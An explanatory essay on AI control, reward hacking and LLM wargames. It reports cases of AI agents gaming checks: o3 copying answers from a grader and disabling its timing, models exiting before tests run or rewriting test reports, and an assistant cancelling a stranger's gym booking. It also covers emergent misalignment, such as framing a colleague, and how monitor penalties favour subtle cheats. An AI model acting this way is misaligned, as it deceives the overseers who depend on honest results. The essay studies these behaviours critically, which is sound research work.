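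Yudkowsky thinks results can be predictable, but he also thinks that machines may escape human control. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), a post written during the match in Seoul, he noted that commentators had thought the early games were close until AlphaGo won them. He suspected that AlphaGo had been ahead for much longer without people seeing it, because it plays to maximise its chance of winning rather than the size of its lead. He thought this was a side effect of how the program works, and that it probably had no model of its human opponent. But he took it to illustrate that people facing a smarter opponent may not know anything is wrong until the end.

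Even if the forecast is for the right result, someone has to be able to check whether that result happened. In chess and Go, the rules determine who has won. The delivery manager could check her forecast of punctual deliveries only against her planner's records, which were false and seemed to confirm it.

Forecasts can also fail when conditions change. In his post, Yudkowsky advised people who thought they had spotted an error by AlphaGo to assume the error was their own. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he called the program "superhuman with bugs" and added a note saying the loss had at least partly invalidated the post.

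The cyclic attacks on KataGo show that ratings cannot represent results that form a circle. The attacker's 97% win rate would put it about 600 Elo points above KataGo, yet it lost to amateurs, who cannot beat KataGo in a normal game. KataGo's rating predicted its results well against opponents who simply tried to play well, but very badly against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses.

Matthias argues in a footnote that even accurate statistical forecasts don't settle the question of responsibility. He says that 97% of lifts might run within 1% of their best performance, but that this wouldn't guarantee against errors. He is right that the average doesn't help the executive on the 34th floor, but people do take responsibility for risks whose outcome they can't predict. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, yet it controls its finances by knowing roughly how many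 will. Whether knowing the failure rate is enough for control depends on how bad a single failure could be.

### Control without knowing the next move

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines control in a way that does not depend on predicting individual actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed the definition for the debate about weapons that select their own targets, where many governments had called for "meaningful human control" without defining it. They point out that a person who presses a button whenever a light goes on is part of the process but hardly controls it. They propose two conditions for control, both adapted from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions.

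Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The condition concerns what the system would do if circumstances were different, so a good record doesn't show that the system meets it. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program relied on the snow rather than the animal, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

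The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No one person meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody intends to misuse it.

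Move 37 largely meets both conditions. DeepMind wanted to win within the rules, and the move served that aim. If DeepMind had wanted to win by as many points as possible, AlphaGo would not have adjusted during the game, but the engineers could have trained a different program, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count designers' reasons as well as operators'. AlphaGo also responded to the facts, because its search began from the actual position on the board, though it did so imperfectly and misjudged its position in the fourth game. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that perfect tracking is unrealistic and that people may have to set a threshold for each purpose. A low threshold is acceptable for a Go match.

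Tracing responsibility is even easier. No engineer could have predicted the move, but they all knew that AlphaGo could only place a stone or resign. The worst outcome was a public defeat, and everyone would have known who was responsible for it.

Matthias asks whether someone could predict the behaviour, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether someone understood the system's abilities and the range of effects it could have. That understanding is far easier to gain in Go, because the rules limit what any move can do. It is harder to gain with an agent that has internet access, even if each of its actions looks more ordinary than move 37. The range of possible effects then matters more for control than the strangeness of the moves.

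The stranded executive's case also looks different on this account. If the building's owner wanted short waits on average, the lifts tracked the owner's reasons but not hers. An owner who knew that the system might keep most waits short by making an occasional one very long can answer for choosing it, and could have asked for a limit on any single wait. Responsibility can rest on an earlier decision, as it does for a drunk driver who was unfit to make good choices at the moment of the crash but had chosen to drink. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without a warning, but calls that a different point. It is arguably the main point, because people can still control the decision to install a system when they cannot control its later behaviour. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily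 create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

Neither condition makes a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The commander is guilty of an unlawful attack even though the weapon is under meaningful human control. The definition also doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track, so people can accept the definition and still disagree about a particular case.

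### Checking a proof and checking a dose

How far people can rely on results depends on how well they can check them, which varies a great deal between fields. Mathematics is close to ideal because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right, however strange the method that produced it.

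Proofs can have the same property. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by a permitted rule. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. It applies the same test whether the author is a student or an AI system, and whether or not a mathematician would have tried the idea. When the new proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are in a formal language, mathematicians can therefore rely on them without having foreseen any of the steps and without trusting the system that wrote them.

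People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote a faulty definition that counted every odd number as prime, the conjecture would become trivial and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines. The proof would be valid, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture. Checking the statement and its definitions is manageable because they are usually much shorter than the proof. A checked proof may also leave mathematicians unable to explain why the theorem is true, so Horvitz and West's worry about shrinking understanding still applies, but it no longer extends to whether the result is correct.

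Medicine has nothing like a kernel. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The program used reinforcement learning, but because it could not experiment on patients, it learned from intensive-care records of what doctors had given and who had survived. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had used.

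Komorowski and colleagues estimated from the records that the program's choices would have led to better results than the doctors' did. In a separate set of records, they found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the program would have recommended. Russell Jeter and colleagues questioned this forecast in 2019, arguing that the apparent benefit could come from the method of evaluation.

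An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the amount of fluid makes no difference to anyone's survival. Doctors give little fluid to 100 mildly ill patients, of whom 5 die, and a lot of fluid to 100 severely ill patients, of whom 30 die. If a program recommends little fluid for everyone, mortality will be 5% among patients whose treatment matched its recommendation and 30% among the rest. The program will appear to save lives, even though its advice makes no difference to survival. Researchers can adjust for recorded measurements of how ill patients were, as Komorowski and colleagues did, but not for something a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down.

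Long treatments add to the difficulty because a program makes a recommendation every few hours, and the records contain few patients whose doctors matched every one. If a doctor has a 30% chance of matching each recommendation, the chance of matching ten in a row is about 6 in a million. Estimates that depend on complete matches can therefore be based on only a few patients, even in a very large database. This makes it harder to judge from the records whether a program is right as it departs further from what doctors do.

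In 2022, Paul Festor, Komorowski and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether the AI Clinician recommended dangerous decisions in treating sepsis. Clinical experts helped define these decisions, such as giving more fluid to a patient who already has too much. The AI Clinician recommended them less often than doctors had made them in most of the scenarios. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty for dangerous choices, which made it safer still by this measure.

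Limiting doses to a safe range constrains the program, like the barrier in front of the pedestrian zone, without anyone having to predict the next dose. It protects patients from errors that doctors already know how to describe. It can't establish that an unfamiliar dose within that range is better than the usual one, and this study also relied on old records. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some patients to the program's recommendations and others to ordinary care, then compare survival rates.

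## When does an unexpected strategy defeat the purpose it was given?

People often can't measure what they want from an AI system, so they train it on a stand-in that is easier to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives common examples, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing automated tests for working code. Sometimes a system finds a strategy that scores well on the stand-in but gives people little or nothing of what they wanted. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. AI labs more often call it reward hacking.

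### How a wider choice can lead to a worse result

Let $U$ be the value of an outcome to the people who set a task, and $R$ the reward they use in its place. Training pushes the system towards the action with the highest $R$ among those it can find. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts its invoices, and it rewards a coding agent for the share of automated tests that the program passes. With invented scores, the agent's options might look like this:

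| Action | Reward $R$ (tests passed, %) | Value $U$ (invoices sorted correctly, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a quick program | 70 | 65 |
| Write a careful program | 90 | 85 |
| Edit the tests so that they always pass | 100 | 0 |

An agent that can only write programs will write the careful one, which has a reward of 90 and a value of 85. If it discovers that it can also edit the tests, it will do that instead, raising the reward to 100 and reducing the value to 0. The company hasn't changed the objective, and the agent has become better at meeting it.

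Finding more options can never lower the best available reward. If $B$ contains every action in $A$ and some others, then

$$\max_{a \in B} R(a) \geq \max_{a \in A} R(a)$$

because the best action in $A$ is still there to choose. Nothing similar holds for $U$, since the agent doesn't choose by $U$. The extra option need not be harmful, though. If it had been an unfamiliar sorting method that passed every test and sorted 95% of the invoices correctly, reward and value would both have risen. Move 37 was an option of this kind, since winning was both AlphaGo's reward and DeepMind's purpose.

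The company's tests would have looked like a good measure before the agent arrived, because they correctly rank the careful program above the quick one and human programmers seldom edit the tests that check their work. A measure that stands in for the real goal can work well for years while people choose familiar options, then fail when a system finds an option that people don't use.

### The boat that never finished

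In the best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a program learned by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the program still scored 20% more on average than human players.

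DeepMind (2020) traces this to reward shaping, in which designers give a system some reward on the way to its goal as well as at the end. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which strategy is best unless it has a form that mathematicians call potential-based. In the simplest version, the designer gives each position $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

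$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a boat earns 100 points for advancing from 300 to 400 metres and loses them if it goes back. A full circle then earns zero. In CoastRunners, however, the targets gave points on every lap, so circling was the better strategy by the program's only measure.

OpenAI suggested several remedies, including having the program learn from human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course. But a program that only imitates people would almost never play anything like move 37 either. OpenAI also suggested human feedback, which leaves the program free to find new strategies but rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. Rogero recalls a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but fooled the person watching by hovering in front of it.

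### A stranger's place at the gym

The boat harmed nobody, but in 2026 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, described a case in which someone outside the task was harmed. A user had asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The gym's booking software showed restrictions to human visitors but did not enforce them, and the assistant booked further ahead than it should have been able to. When the user asked to be moved up a waiting list, the assistant cancelled another person's reservation without being told to.

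Whether this defeated the purpose depends partly on whose purpose counts. The user wanted a better place on the list, and a selfish user might have been pleased. The gym wanted to share its places fairly, and the stranger wanted to keep theirs. Most people would assume that cancelling someone else's booking was forbidden, but the instruction didn't say so.

Liming Zhu, the CSIRO research director who described the case, thinks extra rules may help but that nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find. He proposes that a person or a separate AI system inspect the agent's plan before it acts. A plan that includes cancelling somebody else's booking is hard to predict, but much easier to recognise as a problem once the agent has produced it. Zhu accepts that the supervising system can also be wrong, and would combine it with software limits, reversible actions and human approval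 of critical steps.

### How often models cheat

The gym case is a single anecdote, but researchers have also measured how often models cheat on tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's language model o3 two sets of tasks in software and AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on one set, RE-Bench, and in 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on the other, HCAST.

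One RE-Bench task asked for a very fast program for a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote took the correct answer, already computed, from the running grader and returned it. It also disabled the step that the grader's timing depended on, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, which made it easier to bypass, though the tasks may also have been harder. The true cheating rates may be higher, because METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other caught.

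METR also had people attempt the tasks and paid them more for better scores. It knows of only one person who cheated in a similar way. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and on rare occasions they did. Still, o3's strategies differed from what skilled people usually did, and the people who set the tasks did not allow them.

The boat program had no information about what a race is for, whereas o3 could describe what its users wanted. After o3 planned the trick with the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its cheating matched what users wanted.

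Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR took a task on which o3 often cheated and ran it 20 times with each of several instructions. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", 70% when it asked o3 not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked o3 to use only the methods that the designer had probably intended. Ten percentage points is two runs out of 20, so none of these differences means much.

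More recent models cheat too. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its tests, in which models had to hack into simulated systems within set limits. AISI counted any action outside those limits, or against an explicit rule, as cheating. All five models tried to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs (Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds. They aren't comparable with METR's, because METR used different tasks and a different definition of cheating.

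Cheating rates also depend on how hard it is to succeed honestly. Rogero notes that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start when the tasks get harder. On coding problems with no honest solution, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, and 20% of the time when told not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's own test results. When developers block one way of cheating, models often look for another. The OpenAI agents that hacked into companies in the summer of 2026 were apparently looking for test answers.

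It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, though each had one developer's models as an exception, and a third in which they cheated less. AISI found no clear trend and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. That could mean the model has stopped cheating, or that it cheats in ways or places the test doesn't cover. OpenAI cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

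METR warned in 2025 that penalising cheating could simply make it harder to detect. Suppose, for example, that a passed task earns 1 point, a failed one earns 0, and a cheat that a monitor catches earns −1. Honest attempts at a hard task pass 30% of the time, so they average 0.3. Cheats always pass unless the monitor catches them. It catches a crude cheat 90% of the time, so that cheat averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. It catches a subtle cheat only 10% of the time, so that one averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training will remove the crude cheat and favour the subtle one over honest work. The absence of detected cheating has become another stand-in for honest work. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and then closing them, without penalising the model.

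### When the same shortcut is allowed

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat, and published the results in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study's design at AISI with other models, and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

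The Anthropic researchers first told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the cheats. One cheat ended the program before the tests ran, with a signal that means success. Another returned an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. A third rewrote the test report to say "passed". The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, where these cheats worked.

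Once the model had learned to cheat, researchers tested it in situations unrelated to passing coding tests. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It has the chance to frame someone by inventing a violation.

The training had rewarded only cheating on code, but according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the model also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and acted against those overseeing it. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment". According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed it from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

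MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to broader misconduct. Jose and Stastny report that inoculation prompting prevented this spread more reliably than the study's other remedies. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two of those remedies also worked: preventing the cheating itself and making the safety training more varied.

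Jose and Stastny found the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and scored misconduct by averaging ten measures. The five training runs without permission to cheat ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. When the training prompt included a line such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models cheated, but their misconduct scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

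Golechha and colleagues suggest that training on cheating may shift a model's view of itself from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Language models learn from human writing, in which cheats tend to be dishonest in other ways, so strengthening cheating may also strengthen other dishonest behaviour. Giving the model permission to cheat would break this connection, much as we learn less about someone's character from a punch in a boxing ring than from one in the street. This is still a hypothesis, and Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why giving permission works.

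Giving models permission to cheat also doesn't always work. Golechha and colleagues trained four openly available models, which cheated consistently but did not consistently go on to other misconduct. One model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but gave bad answers to only a few per cent of general questions. Permission brought no clear benefit, and models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misconduct on two tests. Golechha and colleagues think weaker models may not associate cheating with wrongdoing as strongly as Anthropic's does. If so, there would be little association for permission to undo.

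Jose and Stastny also tried to persuade a model in advance that cheating was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the persuasion. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor predictor of what it will learn from cheating.

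Giving a model permission to misbehave during training may leave a problem behind, even when it seems to work. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behaviour, such as obvious lies, with prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models did well on standard tests but misbehaved again when a new prompt resembled the one used in training, sometimes even when its meaning was the opposite. Training models on their own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced this effect but did not remove it.

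In both the Anthropic experiment and its Llama version, the same kind of cheating had very different consequences depending on whether the prompt allowed it. Someone who saw only the code could not have told which model was likely to frame a colleague. Whether a strategy breaks a rule can therefore affect how a system behaves elsewhere, as well as how people should judge the strategy. But permission doesn't make the cheating useful. If the invoice company told its agent that editing the tests was fine, the agent might avoid wider misconduct, but the invoices would still be unsorted. To get them sorted, the company has to protect the tests or reward something else.

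### Too much obedience or too little?

People disagree about whether a system that games its objective is disobeying. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that the greater danger is excessive obedience. In the essay's reading, HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills the crew because it follows the logic of its mission. The essay compares AI agents to genies that grant wishes literally. One real example it gives is YouTube's recommendation system, which promoted controversy and misinformation because they kept people watching.

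The boat race fits this account well. Nothing in the program's training rewarded finishing, so the program did exactly what it was rewarded for doing. The gym assistant fits less well because it did what the user asked but ignored the restrictions shown on the booking page.

The account fits o3 worse, because o3 kept cheating after METR had asked it not to. One could argue that o3 was obeying the reward from its training instead of the user. This has some support from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described by Rogero, in which o3 favoured what a grader would reward over conflicting human instructions, and did so more as training went on. But METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. It was carrying over a habit from training even though the user had explicitly asked it not to cheat. From the user's side, that is disobedience, whether or not o3 has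 goals of its own.

AISI thinks models may sometimes cheat because they genuinely misunderstand the rules. In its tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and even when they admitted to an action, they often described it as allowed.

The disagreement affects which remedy to choose. If a system is too literal, its designers can state the objective more completely. That won't be enough for a system that can already describe what the user wants but does something else. Brookings' proposals, which include stress tests before release, incident reporting and liability rules, would be useful in either case.

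Either way, the people who set the task may not get the result they wanted. This happened in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) did not consider any of these numbers a robust measure of what the model could do.

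## Do language models choose differently from people in simulated wars?

Language models learn first from human writing, so it is more surprising when they choose differently from people than when a Go program that learned from its own games does. Some researchers think language models still differ from people on the gravest choices, including whether to use nuclear weapons. The best-known evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

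### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

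On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intended action and a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

Payne gave the models 30 actions to choose from, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten involved nuclear weapons. Each action had a value from −95 to 1,000, which the models weren't shown. Announcing that the state is considering nuclear weapons had a value of 125, a limited nuclear strike on a military target 450, threatening major cities 850, and attacking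 the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a side chose a nuclear action, there was a 5–15% chance that it would be replaced with an action up to three steps higher, and the opponent wouldn't know the escalation was unintended.

The table shows each model's record against the other two and how often it reached the higher thresholds in its 14 appearances. A game against itself counts as two appearances.

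| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only one of the three all-out attacks was deliberate. Gemini chose it on turn 4 of a scenario in which each side feared the other would strike first. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose lower levels, 950 in one game and 725 in another, and accidents raised both to 1,000.

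The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at levels between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions went further than it had signalled. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust to exploit it later.

GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. It reached 450 every time in games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, compared with 17% of its appearances in games without one. In one game, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win a set of mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It chose a limited nuclear strike, with the reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won.

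The deadlines came with different scenarios, and in some of them the players also learned that their survival was at stake, so Payne couldn't fully separate the two effects. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of a deadline better, in a different game. Across four models, 65% of 80 games ended in war when the players didn't know how long the game would last, and all 80 did when they knew it would last exactly ten periods. Game theory predicts something like this for people too. Nobody can punish an attack in the last period, so a player who expects one has less reason to hold back in the period before. A deadline effect alone therefore doesn't show that models choose differently from people.

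No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of their choices). Payne counts this as restoring the status quo, though a leader whose troops had advanced might well call it a withdrawal.

### What the 95% refers to

A figure of 95% spread with news of the tournament, but accounts differ on what it measures. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to threats in the headline, but also quotes Payne as saying that there was tactical nuclear use, meaning use on the battlefield, in 95% of games.

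Both figures are in Payne's paper, and both can be true. Both sides reached 125 in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21. But reaching 450 is an imperfect measure of nuclear use, because threats to destroy cities, at 850 and 950, also count. Payne notes three occasions when a side apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so up to three of the 20 games may have had no nuclear strike.

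Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in about 75% of games and strategic nuclear threats were made in about half. The paper's figures are 95% and 76%. Live Science's figures are closer to the shares of the tournament's 42 sides that took each step, which were 76% and 43%. Live Science also reports that no model chose all-out war, but Gemini did.

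Nuclear use looks more common when counted by game than by decision, because a long game counts even if it includes only one such choice. Payne lists 28 choices of 450 or more, excluding those made on the final turn of a game. Final turns could add at most 42, two for each game. The models made about 650 choices in total, so between 4% and 11% were 450 or more.

Accounts also differ on how often opponents backed down, though in all of them it was less than a third of the time. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne reports that opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which include signals. For actions of 450 or more, the main text gives 18% and an appendix gives 14% (4 of 28), and Payne doesn't explain the difference. Opponents de-escalated after 27% (77 of 285) of explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) short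 article for general readers, applies the 25% to tactical nuclear use, and Live Science gives the same percentage for nuclear threats.

### What the rules rewarded

The rules of the game gave the models a reason to behave this way. If one side chooses an action with value $a$ and the other an action with value $b$, the first side's territory changes roughly in proportion to

$$a - b$$

and a side wins outright when its lead reaches 5 points. Suppose the opponent launches a major conventional assault, which has a value of 80. Returning to the starting positions (0) leaves a gap of −80, and proposing a ceasefire (−15) makes it −95. Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration (125) turns the gap into +45. There were complications, such as combat losses and a rule that reduced the effect of threatening cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. But a concession always cost territory,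 and the score took no account of civilian deaths.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. According to one, allies would reconsider their commitments if the players backed down. The briefing for the game in which Gemini launched its all-out attack included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." A person who wanted to win might also have decided to attack after reading that.

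The rules can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 played under the same rules and lost all four of its open-ended matches against other models by holding back. But the rules do make the absence of concessions much weaker evidence that models choose differently from people, since a player who never gives up territory in a contest for territory may just be trying to win.

Payne had no human players, so he compares the models with the real leaders who have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Threats alone would not set the models apart, because real leaders also make nuclear threats. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites scholars and expert bodies who warn that such threats are becoming a recurring tool of coercion, and notes that Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Gemini's output described its unpredictability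 as a deliberate tool, much like US president Richard Nixon's "madman theory".

The models' use of nuclear weapons and refusal to concede are more likely to reflect a real difference from people. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended the Cuban Missile Crisis by withdrawing his missiles. But real cities were at risk in 1962, and Khrushchev had no score to maximise. Payne also warns that the historical record may mislead us, because it covers only 80 years and every great-power crisis in that time happened to end without nuclear use.

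### Does a model treat a game as a game?

People in a wargame know that nobody will die, and may take risks they would not take in office. A model might do the same, and then we could learn little from its choices about what it would recommend in a real crisis.

An earlier experiment suggests that what a decision is about affects how models choose. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five model versions, including Claude Sonnet 4, a choice between a safe, a moderate and a risky option with the same expected value. When their team was losing a championship match, they chose the riskiest option 85.6% of the time. In three geopolitical crises written in English, they chose it once in 720 decisions. The models were far more cautious about war than about sport, but caution in this experiment didn't lower the expected payoff, whereas in the 2026 tournament it meant losing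 territory.

Telling a model that it is being tested also changes its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to order a war, given forecasts such as its chance of success and whether civilian casualties would be high. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had mattered most for 17 models, but with the extra sentence civilian casualties mattered most for 12. Chupilkin does not take this as proof of deception, since the models may have been responding to a hint about which answer was wanted.

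*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

These results undermine reassuring conclusions as well as alarming ones. If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, neither a peaceful answer nor a nuclear strike in a simulation is a reliable guide to the advice it would give in reality.

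### Comparing models with people

The first studies of language models in simulated wars also lacked human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run a fictional country for 14 turns, and repeated this with five different models. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated during a simulation. This happened even though some simulations began without a conflict. Without human players for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game.

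*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The researchers had 214 experts play in 48 teams, then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate teams playing the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

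The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and less aggressive in others. All three were more likely to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon select targets automatically. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made less aggressive choices than the experts when they answered directly, and came closer to the experts' level when they first wrote out a discussion between team members. Payne's summary of the study, that models were significantly more aggressive than people, is too simple.

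Unlike human players, the simulated players hardly ever disagreed in those discussions. Lamparth and colleagues described every player as a strict pacifist in some runs and as an aggressive sociopath in others, and the models' choices did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that these three models were poor at imitating a team of varied people. It's weaker evidence about today's models, which are far more capable.

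In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, four crisis simulations that student teams at US universities had already played. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time.

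The drop may be partly due to the procedure. Students discussed the results of the first round before making their second choices, whereas the published prompt requires the model to answer for both rounds in a single response. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round.

The students also did not stand far apart from the models as a group. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the models scored 0.41 among themselves and 0.39 with the students included. Solopova and colleagues compared the models with only one set of student decisions, so it is unclear how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first.

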